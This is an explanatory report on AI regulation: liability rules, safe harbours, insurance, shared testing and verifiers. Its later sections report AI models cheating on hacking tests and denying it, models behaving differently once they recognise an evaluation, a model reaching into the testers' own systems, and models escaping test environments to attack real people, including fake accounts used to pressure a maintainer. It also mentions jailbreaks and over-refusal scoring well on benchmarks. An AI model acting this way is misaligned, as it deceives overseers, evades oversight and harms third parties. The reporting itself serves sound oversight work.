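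The 6% for AI devices can't be compared fairly with the one in ten for breakthrough devices. The figures cover different products that had been on sale for different lengths of time, and neither accounts for how many patients used them. Recalls are also a poor guide to harm from software, because a company can often correct a program remotely within days, but the program's earlier mistakes remain in patients' records.

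### The UK's 44 recommendations

The UK is now trying to redesign its whole system for regulating medical AI. In September 2025 the MHRA, which also runs the AI Airlock sandbox, set up a commission to advise on rules that would be "Safe, Fast and Trusted", as the MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) puts it. The commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The foreword to its report, the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), says the changes are meant both to improve safety and to accelerate beneficial innovation.

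The recommendations come under three headings. The first, proportionate regulation over a product's whole life, aims at both goals. Under proportionate rules, a low-risk tool, such as one that sorts appointment requests, should get through with fewer checks. Checks would also continue after launch, when a tool like the X-ray reader may start to get worse.

The second heading, responsibility across the health system and safe management, is mainly about safety. A developer may not know that a hospital has bought new scanners, and the hospital may not know that they can affect the software, so somebody has to be responsible for noticing. The MHRA says health professionals could get better evidence about AI tools, clearer responsibilities and more training.

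The third is trust, transparency and predictability. Predictable rules mostly help speed, because a company can plan its tests before it builds the product. Transparency can help both speed and safety, since hospitals that can see how tools were tested may buy good ones sooner and avoid bad ones. Patients should also get clearer information and more chances to raise concerns.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), which sets out first steps for each. None has a track record yet, and the order in which the government carries them out could matter a great deal. Reducing the checks on low-risk tools may need little more than new guidance. Tracking how thousands of programs perform in hospitals requires staff, money and shared data, so it will probably take longer. If the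 lighter checks come first, patients will get products approved more quickly before anyone can notice the faults.

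## Does clearer liability lead to more and safer innovation?

Regulators do most of their testing and approval before a product is sold, whereas liability makes a firm pay for harm afterwards. Companies and legislators often ask for "clearer" liability, by which they may mean changing how much a firm can expect to pay, which firm has to pay, or how predictable the payment is.

Suppose a chemical company earns $1 million a year selling plastic to makers of medical implants, and each year there is a 1% chance that a court will order it to pay injured patients $500 million. Its expected loss is $5 million a year, five times what it earns, so it stops selling to implant makers. If the same level of liability fell instead on an implant maker that earns $50 million from the product, that company would probably stay in business and spend money on a safer design.

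Predictability matters too. If the chemical company's lawyers can only put the chance between 0.1% and 5%, its expected loss is anywhere from $500,000 to $25 million. The business is worth keeping if the expected loss is near $500,000, but a cautious company won't assume it is that low.

### Negligence, strict liability and safe harbours

Under a negligence rule, an injured person has to show that the firm failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the firm pays even if it was careful. For products, the injured person usually has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

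Suppose a firm can spend $1 million on a precaution that prevents $2 million of expected harm, but no reasonable precaution could prevent another $3 million. The firm has a reason to take the precaution under either negligence or strict liability. Victims bear the remaining $3 million under negligence, while the firm bears it under strict liability. Strict liability therefore costs the firm more, but it may also be clearer, because the firm doesn't have to guess which precautions a judge will later call reasonable.

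A safe harbour (conditional protection from lawsuits) can reduce liability, make it more predictable, or shift it to someone else, depending on how the legislature writes it.

### When suppliers walked away

Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw joint implants in the 1980s. Surgeons liked them until they began to break up inside patients and damage the bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants. DuPont had sold Vitek about five cents' worth of material per implant and earned a few thousand dollars in total. It faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

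Makers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits at about the same time. DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. These companies also supplied materials for products such as pacemakers and heart valves, which were unrelated to the original failures.

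*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) uses difference-in-differences to compare patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. It excludes jaw and breast implants because patients might simply have lost confidence in them. The working paper (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices from 1990 to 1995, to about 0.98 patents a year in each narrow technical category instead of the expected 1.54. Applications to the FDA for high-risk implants also fell, perhaps by half.

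Two findings suggest that the withdrawal of suppliers was the cause, rather than lower demand from patients or implant makers' fear of lawsuits against themselves. The number of implant operations did not fall relative to other operations, and American firms cut back more than foreign firms, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. The suppliers' own polymer patents held steady, because implants were a tiny part of the polymer business.

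Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain how a lawsuit against one company can stop invention at another. Suppose a material costs nothing to produce, and the most that each implant maker would pay for a unit is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The supplier earns most by charging 0.5, and half of the implant makers buy. If each unit also brings an expected legal cost of *l*, the most profitable price rises to (1 + *l*)/2. With *l* at 0.4, the price is 0.7 and only 30% buy. Once *l* reaches 1, no implant maker will pay more than the expected legal cost, so the supplier leaves the market and the implant makers lose their material, even though nobody has sued them.

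Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It exempts suppliers of implant materials from liability unless the material is faulty or the supplier helped to design, test or make the implant. Four or five years later, implant patenting returned to its earlier level relative to other devices. It did not rise above that level, which suggests that the inventions missing from the 1990s were lost rather than postponed.

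The evidence that the law caused this recovery is weaker than the evidence for the fall. Galasso and Luo call it only suggestive. Implant makers had also found new suppliers and offered stronger guarantees to the old ones, and either could have contributed to the recovery.

The common law already gave suppliers a defence before 1998, and DuPont's record at trial shows that it worked. But suppliers could not use it without spending years in court. The 1998 law lets them ask a judge to dismiss the case early. By 2016, suppliers had invoked the law five times and won each time. So the reform may have helped more by making rulings quick and certain than by changing who would finally pay.

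The study did not measure whether patients were safer with fewer new implants. Some of the lost devices might have failed as badly as Vitek's. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they warn that this figure is only illustrative and does not fully account for the harm the devices might have caused.

### When patients sue the maker

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) examined the more usual case, in which patients sue the product's manufacturer. They followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020 and matched the firms' FDA applications with large groups of lawsuits that federal courts had combined. Patients filed more than 215,000 of these lawsuits against 16 of the firms.

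While firms were fighting these lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, they were about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in the affected category. Their competitors in that category also slowed down, but by less. Applications in other categories did not fall, even for closely related technologies, and the firms patented as much as before. Applications in the affected category recovered soon after the litigation ended.

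One reason for the pause may be that if a company launches a safer version during a trial, the patients' lawyers may present it as evidence that the old one was defective, so the company's own lawyers may advise it to wait. The company may also not know what safety standard the court or the FDA will demand next. If these explanations are right, lawsuits can delay the improvements they are supposed to encourage.

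However, the devices did seem to become safer. Those that firms introduced during and after litigation were less likely to be linked to deaths and injuries than those introduced before it, and firms filed more patents related to safety. Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to measuring both innovation and harm. It found safer products, a temporary slowdown in getting them to patients, and no measurable decline in invention.

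The study covers only large firms, which can survive seven years in court. A start-up with one product might fail before the recovery.

### Level, placement and predictability

Two earlier studies found that more liability went with more innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs in the 1980s also spent more on research relative to their size. This is only a correlation, and makers of risky products such as medicines may do more research anyway. Galasso and Luo (2017) used a better comparison. They found that when some US states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, medical device patenting fell there relative to other states. Doctors who were less worried about lawsuits may have had less reason to buy devices that prevent mistakes.

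Together, the four studies contradict the simple view that less liability means more innovation. More liability seems to encourage inventions that reduce risk, at least when it falls on people who can choose or design safer products. Who bears the liability may matter more than how much of it there is. DuPont, which sold Vitek a material used in jaw implants, could not make the implants safer, knew little about how Vitek had used the material, and earned almost nothing from the sale, so the only precaution it could take was to stop supplying implant makers.

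The evidence on predictability is less direct, because no study isolated its effect. The lawsuits of the 1990s raised the costs suppliers expected and made those costs harder to estimate, and Galasso and Luo do not try to separate the two effects. But suppliers left even though DuPont kept winning in court, and device makers resumed launching products once their cases ended. Both facts suggest that unresolved liability can do more damage to innovation than an unfavourable ruling.

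Galasso and Luo expect liability to cause problems when large companies supply many industries, their customers are small enough to go bankrupt, and the risk is hard to estimate or insure. They mention AI as a likely case. A large developer may sell access to one language model to thousands of businesses, including a few medical start-ups that bring it little revenue. If one of the start-ups injures patients and goes bankrupt, the patients' lawyers will consider suing the developer. The developer could respond by improving the model, which DuPont could not do with its polymer, or by forbidding medical uses.

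### Europe chooses strict liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects that cause death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. Manufacturers also remain responsible for faults they introduce through later updates. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect, or the defect's link to the harm, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is likely to be true.

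The directive gives firms one set of rules in all EU countries, but a company cannot escape liability just by showing that it met a harmonised standard. If it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court will presume that the product was defective. Such rules probably include those of the AI Act, but the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027 or later. For at least a year, then, companies will be liable for defective AI without the rules and standards that would help them show what counts as safe.

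The directive puts liability mainly on the company that sells the finished product, but victims can also claim from the maker of a defective component, which could include the developer of an underlying AI model. The component maker has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the finished product. American suppliers were in a similar position before 1998, when they had to prove in court that they were not legally liable.

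Someone rejected by a biased hiring tool will usually get nothing under the directive, because losing a job opportunity is not an injury or damage to property. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which could have covered such cases. It would have helped victims get evidence and let courts presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. These claims remain subject to the national laws of 27 countries, so neither the applicant nor the company that sells the tool has gained any certainty.

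### American offers of protection

American bills have more often offered developers protection from lawsuits in exchange for safety measures. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act) would give AI developers immunity when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client and the product makes an error. In return, developers would have to publish a description of how they trained and tested the product, and the instructions that shape its behaviour. They would also have to warn professionals about known failures, and update all this within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault.

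The immunity covers ordinary carelessness but not recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing. The bill defines an error to include output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. A developer that knows its software sometimes suggests the wrong dose could therefore disclose the fault, leave it unfixed, and perhaps still escape liability, unless a court found this reckless.

Most of the liability would then fall on the professional. The 2017 study of malpractice law gives some support for this, since doctors who may have to pay for mistakes have a reason to demand safer tools, and the published documents would help them choose. But a doctor can't inspect a language model the way she might inspect a scalpel. The bill would also do little for software that acts alone, such as Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah once physicians stop approving them in advance. Congress had not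 passed the bill by August 2026, and it will lapse if still pending when the current Congress ends in January.

California's SB 813 began with a stronger offer and ended with a much weaker one. The successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how the legal protection shrank. Suppose a medical chatbot passes an independent check, later injures a patient, and emails show that its developer had known about the fault:

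| Version of SB 813 | Legal effect of passing the check | What the emails could change |
|---|---|---|
| Original bill | A defence to claims for injury or property damage | Little, if the certificate was valid at the time |
| First major revision | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, unless the patient proves otherwise | They could defeat the presumption |
| Law as signed | The audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case | The court weighs them together with the audit |

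The law firm Pillsbury called the original version of SB 813 a "certification shield". The governor signed the final version on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes checks by independent verification organisations voluntary and does not make a developer liable merely for failing to meet a standard. The state has until January 2028 to write the criteria for these organisations, so developers may have to wait more than a year to hire one.

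The final version gives a developer little certainty, because two juries could give the same audit very different weight. But it requires nothing in return and leaves the developer with the usual reasons to be careful. The middle version may have been better, because it would have given honest developers some confidence while letting patients use evidence of what a particular company knew.

Another California law, AB 316, makes liability more predictable for both victims and companies. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* explains that, since January 2026, a business that develops, modifies or uses AI cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

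Illinois considered limiting AI developers' liability for much larger disasters. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power or exceeded a set amount of computation in training. It defined "critical harms" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused through weapons of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by an AI acting on its own. A developer that had published a safety plan, followed it, and reported its test results would be liable for these harms only if it had caused them intentionally or recklessly.

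Cutinello, a reporter for The Daily Line, describes the bill as an initiative of OpenAI. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that critics considered it unusually permissive. One weakness was that developers would write their own safety plans. The bill listed topics a plan had to cover, such as testing and cybersecurity, but did not set a required level of safety for models. A developer could therefore lose its protection by failing once to follow a cautious plan, but would keep it if it fully followed a lax one.

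SB 3444 stalled when the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). On 6 July, the governor instead signed a law that requires large AI companies to have risk plans and yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law. Large developers will now have to do much of what SB 3444 would have rewarded with immunity.

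### Can conditions replace the threat of a lawsuit?

The main argument against safe harbours is that protected firms will take less care, since a firm that can't be sued may save money by not fixing a fault. In the 2024 study, lawsuits were followed by safer devices, which suggests that the threat of paying damages makes firms more careful. Some of Rogers's results also suggest this.

Defenders reply that a safe harbour can make the same precaution a condition of protection. If the law requires a test that would reveal the fault, and protects only firms that fix what the test finds, a firm still has to pay for the repair. But it no longer has to fear spending heavily, as DuPont did, to prove in a lawsuit that it did nothing wrong.

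A list of legal conditions works only for precautions that somebody thought to include. A firm usually knows more about its product than the legislature does, and liability gives it a reason to act on that knowledge, while a list gives it a reason only to meet the listed conditions. This difference matters most for new technology, where the list is likely to be incomplete, and less for a mature product with well-known faults.

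The conditions for liability protection also vary. The RISE Act mainly requires disclosure, which helps a careful buyer but doesn't require the developer to fix anything. SB 3444 requires a developer to keep its own promises. Neither sets a minimum level of safety. A presumption of reasonable care, with an exception for faults the firm knew about and could have fixed, would come closer to replacing the incentive the protection removes.

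Disclosure may be more useful if companies remain liable than if it earns them immunity. From 1999 to 2019 the FDA kept reports of injuries and malfunctions for about 100 types of medical device in an unpublished database. Galasso and Luo found that the availability of public reports substantially affected whether patients sued. Patients and their lawyers can't act on a pattern of injuries they don't know about. If AI developers had to publish reports of serious incidents and remained liable for them, the reports would strengthen their incentive to be careful. With immunity, the reports would still show what had gone wrong, but the people harmed would have no way to recover their losses.

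### What insurers will cover

Insurance makes a firm's costs more predictable, and it can also help keep liability from shifting to the firm's suppliers. After DuPont left the market, many of the remaining suppliers agreed to sell only to implant makers that could prove they had enough insurance or other assets to cover claims. If medical AI start-ups carried such insurance, injured patients would have less reason to sue the developer of the underlying model, and the developer would have less reason to ban medical uses.

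Many ordinary business insurance policies do not mention AI, which leaves companies unsure whether they are covered. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. An exclusion makes it clearer what is covered, but a hospital whose policy has one may decide not to buy generative AI software.

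Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began to offer policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses each system before insuring it. This is a private version of a safe harbour, in which a firm gets financial certainty by passing a test. The insurer has a reason to design a good test, since it pays if the system fails.

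AI is difficult to insure because many customers may depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If all the businesses use one model that either works or fails for everybody, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is the same, but very few insurers could survive the bad year. Insurers may therefore cap what they pay, which leaves the largest losses uncovered.

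### When the damage exceeds what a firm can pay

Suppose a developer has $2 billion in assets, and each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its model will cause $20 billion in damage. The expected harm is $20 million a year, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $2 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $5 million a year would save society $15 million a year on net, but the developer would spend $3 million a year more than it saved. Making the developer strictly liable, or doubling the damages, would not change this calculation.

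Supporters of a bill like SB 3444 could argue that the threat of lawsuits achieves little at this scale, so the public loses little by trading it for firm safety duties. This is partly right, but a developer that could lose $2 billion is still more careful than one that faces no loss. The trade would be worthwhile only if the duties were demanding enough to make the developer buy the $5 million safeguard, and a plan that the developer writes for itself may not be demanding enough.

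A government could require developers to hold more capital or insurance. Requiring them to cover the full $20 billion would restore the incentive, but small developers could not afford it, and insurers might refuse to sell that much coverage to anyone. If they refused, the requirement would amount to a ban on the riskiest models. Whether the ban was a mistake would depend on whether insurers had judged the danger correctly or could not measure it.

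The United States has dealt with this problem differently in other industries. A 1986 law limited vaccine makers' liability and set up a fund, supported by a tax on vaccines, that compensates people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. This keeps manufacturers in the market and pays victims, but a maker with a poor safety record pays the same tax on each dose as a careful one. Under the Price-Anderson Act, owners of nuclear reactors buy private insurance, and if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage, all owners must contribute up to a limit. Each owner therefore has a financial interest in how safely the others run their reactors. The largest AI developers could form a similar pool, though it would help much less after a disaster that damaged all of them at once.

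## Can shared testing help developers and regulators alike?

A pool in which AI developers pay for one another's accidents would work only if each developer could check how safe the others' models are. Regulators, insurers and hospitals also want to know this. Developers do much of the testing themselves, and there are economic reasons to expect them to do too little.

Suppose ten companies sell chatbots that advise nurses on drug doses. Designing a good test for dangerous advice costs €500,000, and running it on one product costs €20,000. The test is worth €200,000 to each company in avoided accidents and extra sales. No company will spend €520,000 to gain €200,000, so nobody builds the test, although it would be worth €2 million to the ten together. If they share one test, the total cost is €700,000, or €70,000 each, and every company gains €130,000 after costs. But each would gain more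 by letting the other nine pay for the design, so they may never agree. A government or an industry body can solve this by building the test itself or charging every company a fee to fund it.

Buyers also have good reason to doubt a company's own test results, because a company that writes its own test can choose questions its chatbot handles well. Suppose half of all chatbots are safe, and safe ones always pass. Suppose also that half of the unsafe ones pass their makers' tests, but only one in ten passes an outsider's test. A hospital could then be 67% sure that a chatbot is safe if it passed its maker's test, and 91% sure if it passed the outsider's.

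Sharing a test has drawbacks, though. Suppose all ten chatbots run on the same underlying model and have the same fault, which any one test has a 60% chance of catching. If ten companies build ten different tests, somebody will almost certainly find the fault and may warn the others. With a single shared test, there is a 40% chance that nobody finds it. A compromise is to share three tests and run all of them on every product. That costs €2.1 million, less than half of the €5.2 million for ten separate tests, and catches the fault 94% of the time. (Real tests tend to miss the same things, so the true figure would be lower.)

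A shared test is also harder to keep secret. One leak of the questions spoils it for everyone, because companies can then train their models on the answers.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023, tests the most advanced models, often before their release. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems, including work on their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology.

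AISI also gives away its testing software. In its main program, Inspect, a test consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for letting a model attempt them, and a rule for scoring the results. Anyone with a new model can run an existing test on it, which saves much of the work of designing one. AISI can publish the software and still keep sensitive questions secret. In June 2026, AISI released more of the programs behind its tests.

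Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. Combined with another exploit, they let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports on ways around the same product's safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering changes. These accounts come from the companies themselves, but they describe specific faults and repairs, which most of the evidence on sandboxes does not.

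*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak" (a general way around a model's safety rules) rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Every system was still vulnerable. Developers were also working on their own safeguards, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from AISI's testing.

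There is much less evidence that this testing speeds anything up. Neither country requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model, so a good test result can't speed up approval. A developer may even save time by skipping the test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to demand a model, and in September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the American scheme for testing how well models can hack, which the White House finalised in August, is also voluntary. A tester that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason not to annoy it, even if the company doesn't pay the tester.

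The two governments also belong to an international network with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. Until recently it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but its name now includes "measurement, evaluation and science" instead of "safety". In July it completed its first guidance on good testing practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Members have tested models together in ten languages and found safeguards somewhat weaker outside English, which testing only in English would miss. The network could save developers a lot of time if each member accepted the others' results, but so far members mostly share methods.

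*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes AISI's aim as developing good practice that could later inform formal standards, rather than imposing requirements. This could help with the lack of standards that delayed the EU's high-risk rules, since it is hard to write a standard for something nobody knows how to measure.

### Testing ordinary products

Most companies that use AI need to know whether a particular product works in their own setting. In 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI, including a hospital and a bank, with 16 specialist testing firms. The main lesson was that general tests were a poor guide to how a product performs in a specific use, so the testers often had to create new test data. This limits how much work sharing can save. Ten companies with similar chatbots for drug dosing can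 share a test, but a hospital and a bank can share little more than the software that runs their tests.

Since 2023, the EU has helped pay for shared testing facilities in health care, manufacturing, farming and cities. Their combined budget is more than €220 million over five years, about half of it from the EU. A company that makes a weeding robot, for instance, can test the robot on a working farm that the company could not afford to equip itself. A product that passes such a trial is not presumed to meet the AI Act, so its maker still has to prove compliance separately.

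MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades chatbots on how often they give harmful answers. Its AILuminate benchmark, launched in December 2024, has about 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard. Developers can practise on half of the prompts, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for the official grade. If a chatbot answers 99% of the practice prompts safely but only 93% of the hidden ones, it has probably memorised answers from being trained on the practice set.

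None of these three schemes appears to have published evidence that its tests sped up sales or approvals, or a count of the faults that companies fixed. The EU could fairly easily check the effect on approvals by comparing how long medical AI products take to get their certificates with and without a report from the health facility, though more careful companies might be more likely to ask for a report.

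### Private verifiers

Governments could also license private companies to do the testing, which would add capacity without hiring more civil servants. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, a bill introduced in the 2025–26 session, shows how a licensed independent verification organisation would work:

1. The organisation names the risks it wants to check, such as harmful medical advice. For each, it proposes an acceptable level of risk and a way to measure it.
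2. The state attorney general grants a licence if the plan is adequate and the organisation is independent of the AI industry. The licence covers only risks for which the plan is good enough.
3. A developer that wants to can ask the organisation to verify its product. The organisation keeps monitoring the product afterwards and can order corrections.
4. The organisation must withdraw its verification if the developer ignores those orders or stops cooperating.

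In return, a verified developer would get some protection from lawsuits. The organisation would also have to send an annual report to the legislature, the attorney general and the state auditor, and a state advisory council would publish a redacted version.

The attorney general must revoke a verifier's licence if a product it verified causes a material harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent, but may let the verifier correct the problem first. This gives the verifier a strong reason to be careful, but it's a crude measure of quality. If a verifier has 50 clients, and each has a 1% chance of such an accident each year, there is about a 40% chance of at least one accident a year, even if unverified products are ten times as dangerous. An official would also hesitate to revoke a licence that 50 companies depend on. Comparing accident rates among verified and unverified products would be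 fairer.

California's new law, SB 813, leaves most such details to officials, but it does address payment. The verifier may charge the company it tests a reasonable market rate, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a pass, but a company unhappy with its result can still hire another verifier the next year. If a client is worth $200,000 a year and usually stays for five years, honestly reporting that it failed could cost the verifier $1 million.

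A companion law will require anyone who sells audits of compliance with state AI law to register from 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not take on a client if they have a financial interest that would impair their independence. An early draft would also have banned them from accepting a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, but CalMatters' summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting one during the audit. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, a software trade group worried that AI auditing was immature and expensive.

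The best evidence on who should choose and pay the tester comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo and three colleagues found that these auditors reported only 7% of plants as exceeding the limit on particles, when 59% actually exceeded it. For a random half of the plants in their experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and repeated some of the measurements to check them. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants then polluted less.

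A private tester can make an industry cleaner if the client can't choose it or pay it directly, and if its work is subject to spot checks. SB 813 doesn't assign verifiers to developers. A state could collect a fee from every developer that wants verification, pick a verifier at random from those with the right expertise, and retest one product in 20. But the Gujarat study did not measure whether honest audits slowed factories down, and smokestack emissions are much easier to measure than a chatbot's safety.

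### When Boeing certified its own aircraft

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered new flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane, but Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf had done much of the work. By November 2016 they were responsible for 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules.

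Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but many FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who worked for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

Delegating safety checks to Boeing did not save time in the end, because the FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, which cost the company more than $20 billion.

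But the agency can't easily do everything itself. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress kept the system and changed it. Under a law passed in December 2020:

- the FAA approves each person who works on its behalf at a manufacturer
- manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move a plane's controls without the pilot
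- the FAA must examine assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical features
- managers may not interfere with employees doing the FAA's work

These reforms have helped only partly. In 2024, an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing's new structure had reduced but not eliminated managers' opportunities to retaliate against these employees.

An independent AI verifier would start from a better position because its staff would not work for the company they were judging. But it would still depend on the company for information, including about changes made after its assessment. Boeing changed MCAS after engineers had made their early safety assessments, and an AI developer can alter a model in an afternoon. Ohio's bill would require verifiers to specify how developers must report significant changes, including any retraining after verification.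 The government also needs some experts of its own to judge the quality of verifiers.

### High scores and recognised tests

A test can also fail even when everyone is honest, because developers improve whatever it measures. If a benchmark counts harmful answers, a chatbot that refuses half of all medical questions will score very well but be of little use to a nurse.

AI models can raise their test scores by cheating. For example, a model asked to break into a practice computer may instead look for the answer in the test software. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models AISI tested on hacking tasks cheated. Most denied it when asked. When a setup mistake made one task impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. AISI says this did no damage.

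Cheating of this kind makes a model look more capable than it is. A regulator might then overestimate the danger, which wastes time but is fairly safe. Underestimating the danger is worse, and a regulator will do that if a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar until 2015, when the public learned that their software reduced emissions during laboratory tests. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas AI models seem to have learned to recognise tests as a side effect of becoming more capable.

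On 2 December, AISI published a report on how well people can monitor AI models. Its technical version, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. In 96% of runs in one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

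A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic reports how often its models notice a test but gives little or no estimate of how much this changes their behaviour. A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took 34% of the time. This fell to 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

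If those figures were typical, and the model recognised 80% of tests without being told, a regulator would measure a cheating rate of about 12% when the real rate was 34%. Running each test twice, with and without such a sentence, would at least show how sensitive a model is to it. Checking samples of the model's real work after release would be better, because that work is not a test.

### Tests that reached the real world

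In 2026, some tests of dangerous abilities affected people outside the tests. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking test. The institute had run the test 122 times on several models, with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model acted against real people or organisations without permission in ten of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

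Anthropic had already found four similar incidents in its own testing, in which Claude models got into outsiders' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), one outside company had built all of the tests involved. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) recounts how Google's Gemini also broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several companies. Anthropic's cases illustrate another drawback of sharing tests, which is that when many come from one supplier, a mistake in its setup can affect all of them.

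AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised three changes before resuming them. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it has tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor tests while they run, and reassessed how it designs them. It restarted most of its testing around the start of October. Anthropic searched 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other incident as serious as the four, one of which its first search had missed. The Australian government has published guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*.

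These safeguards were overdue, but they may make the tests less informative. A real attacker has internet access, so a model tested without it may seem less dangerous than it is. A model may also recognise a sealed network as a test more easily. Testers could build a closed copy of part of the internet, with working websites and simulated people who answer messages. This would be expensive to build and need constant updating, so it is a good candidate for joint funding by developers and governments.

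## Does the argument hold for the most capable AI models?

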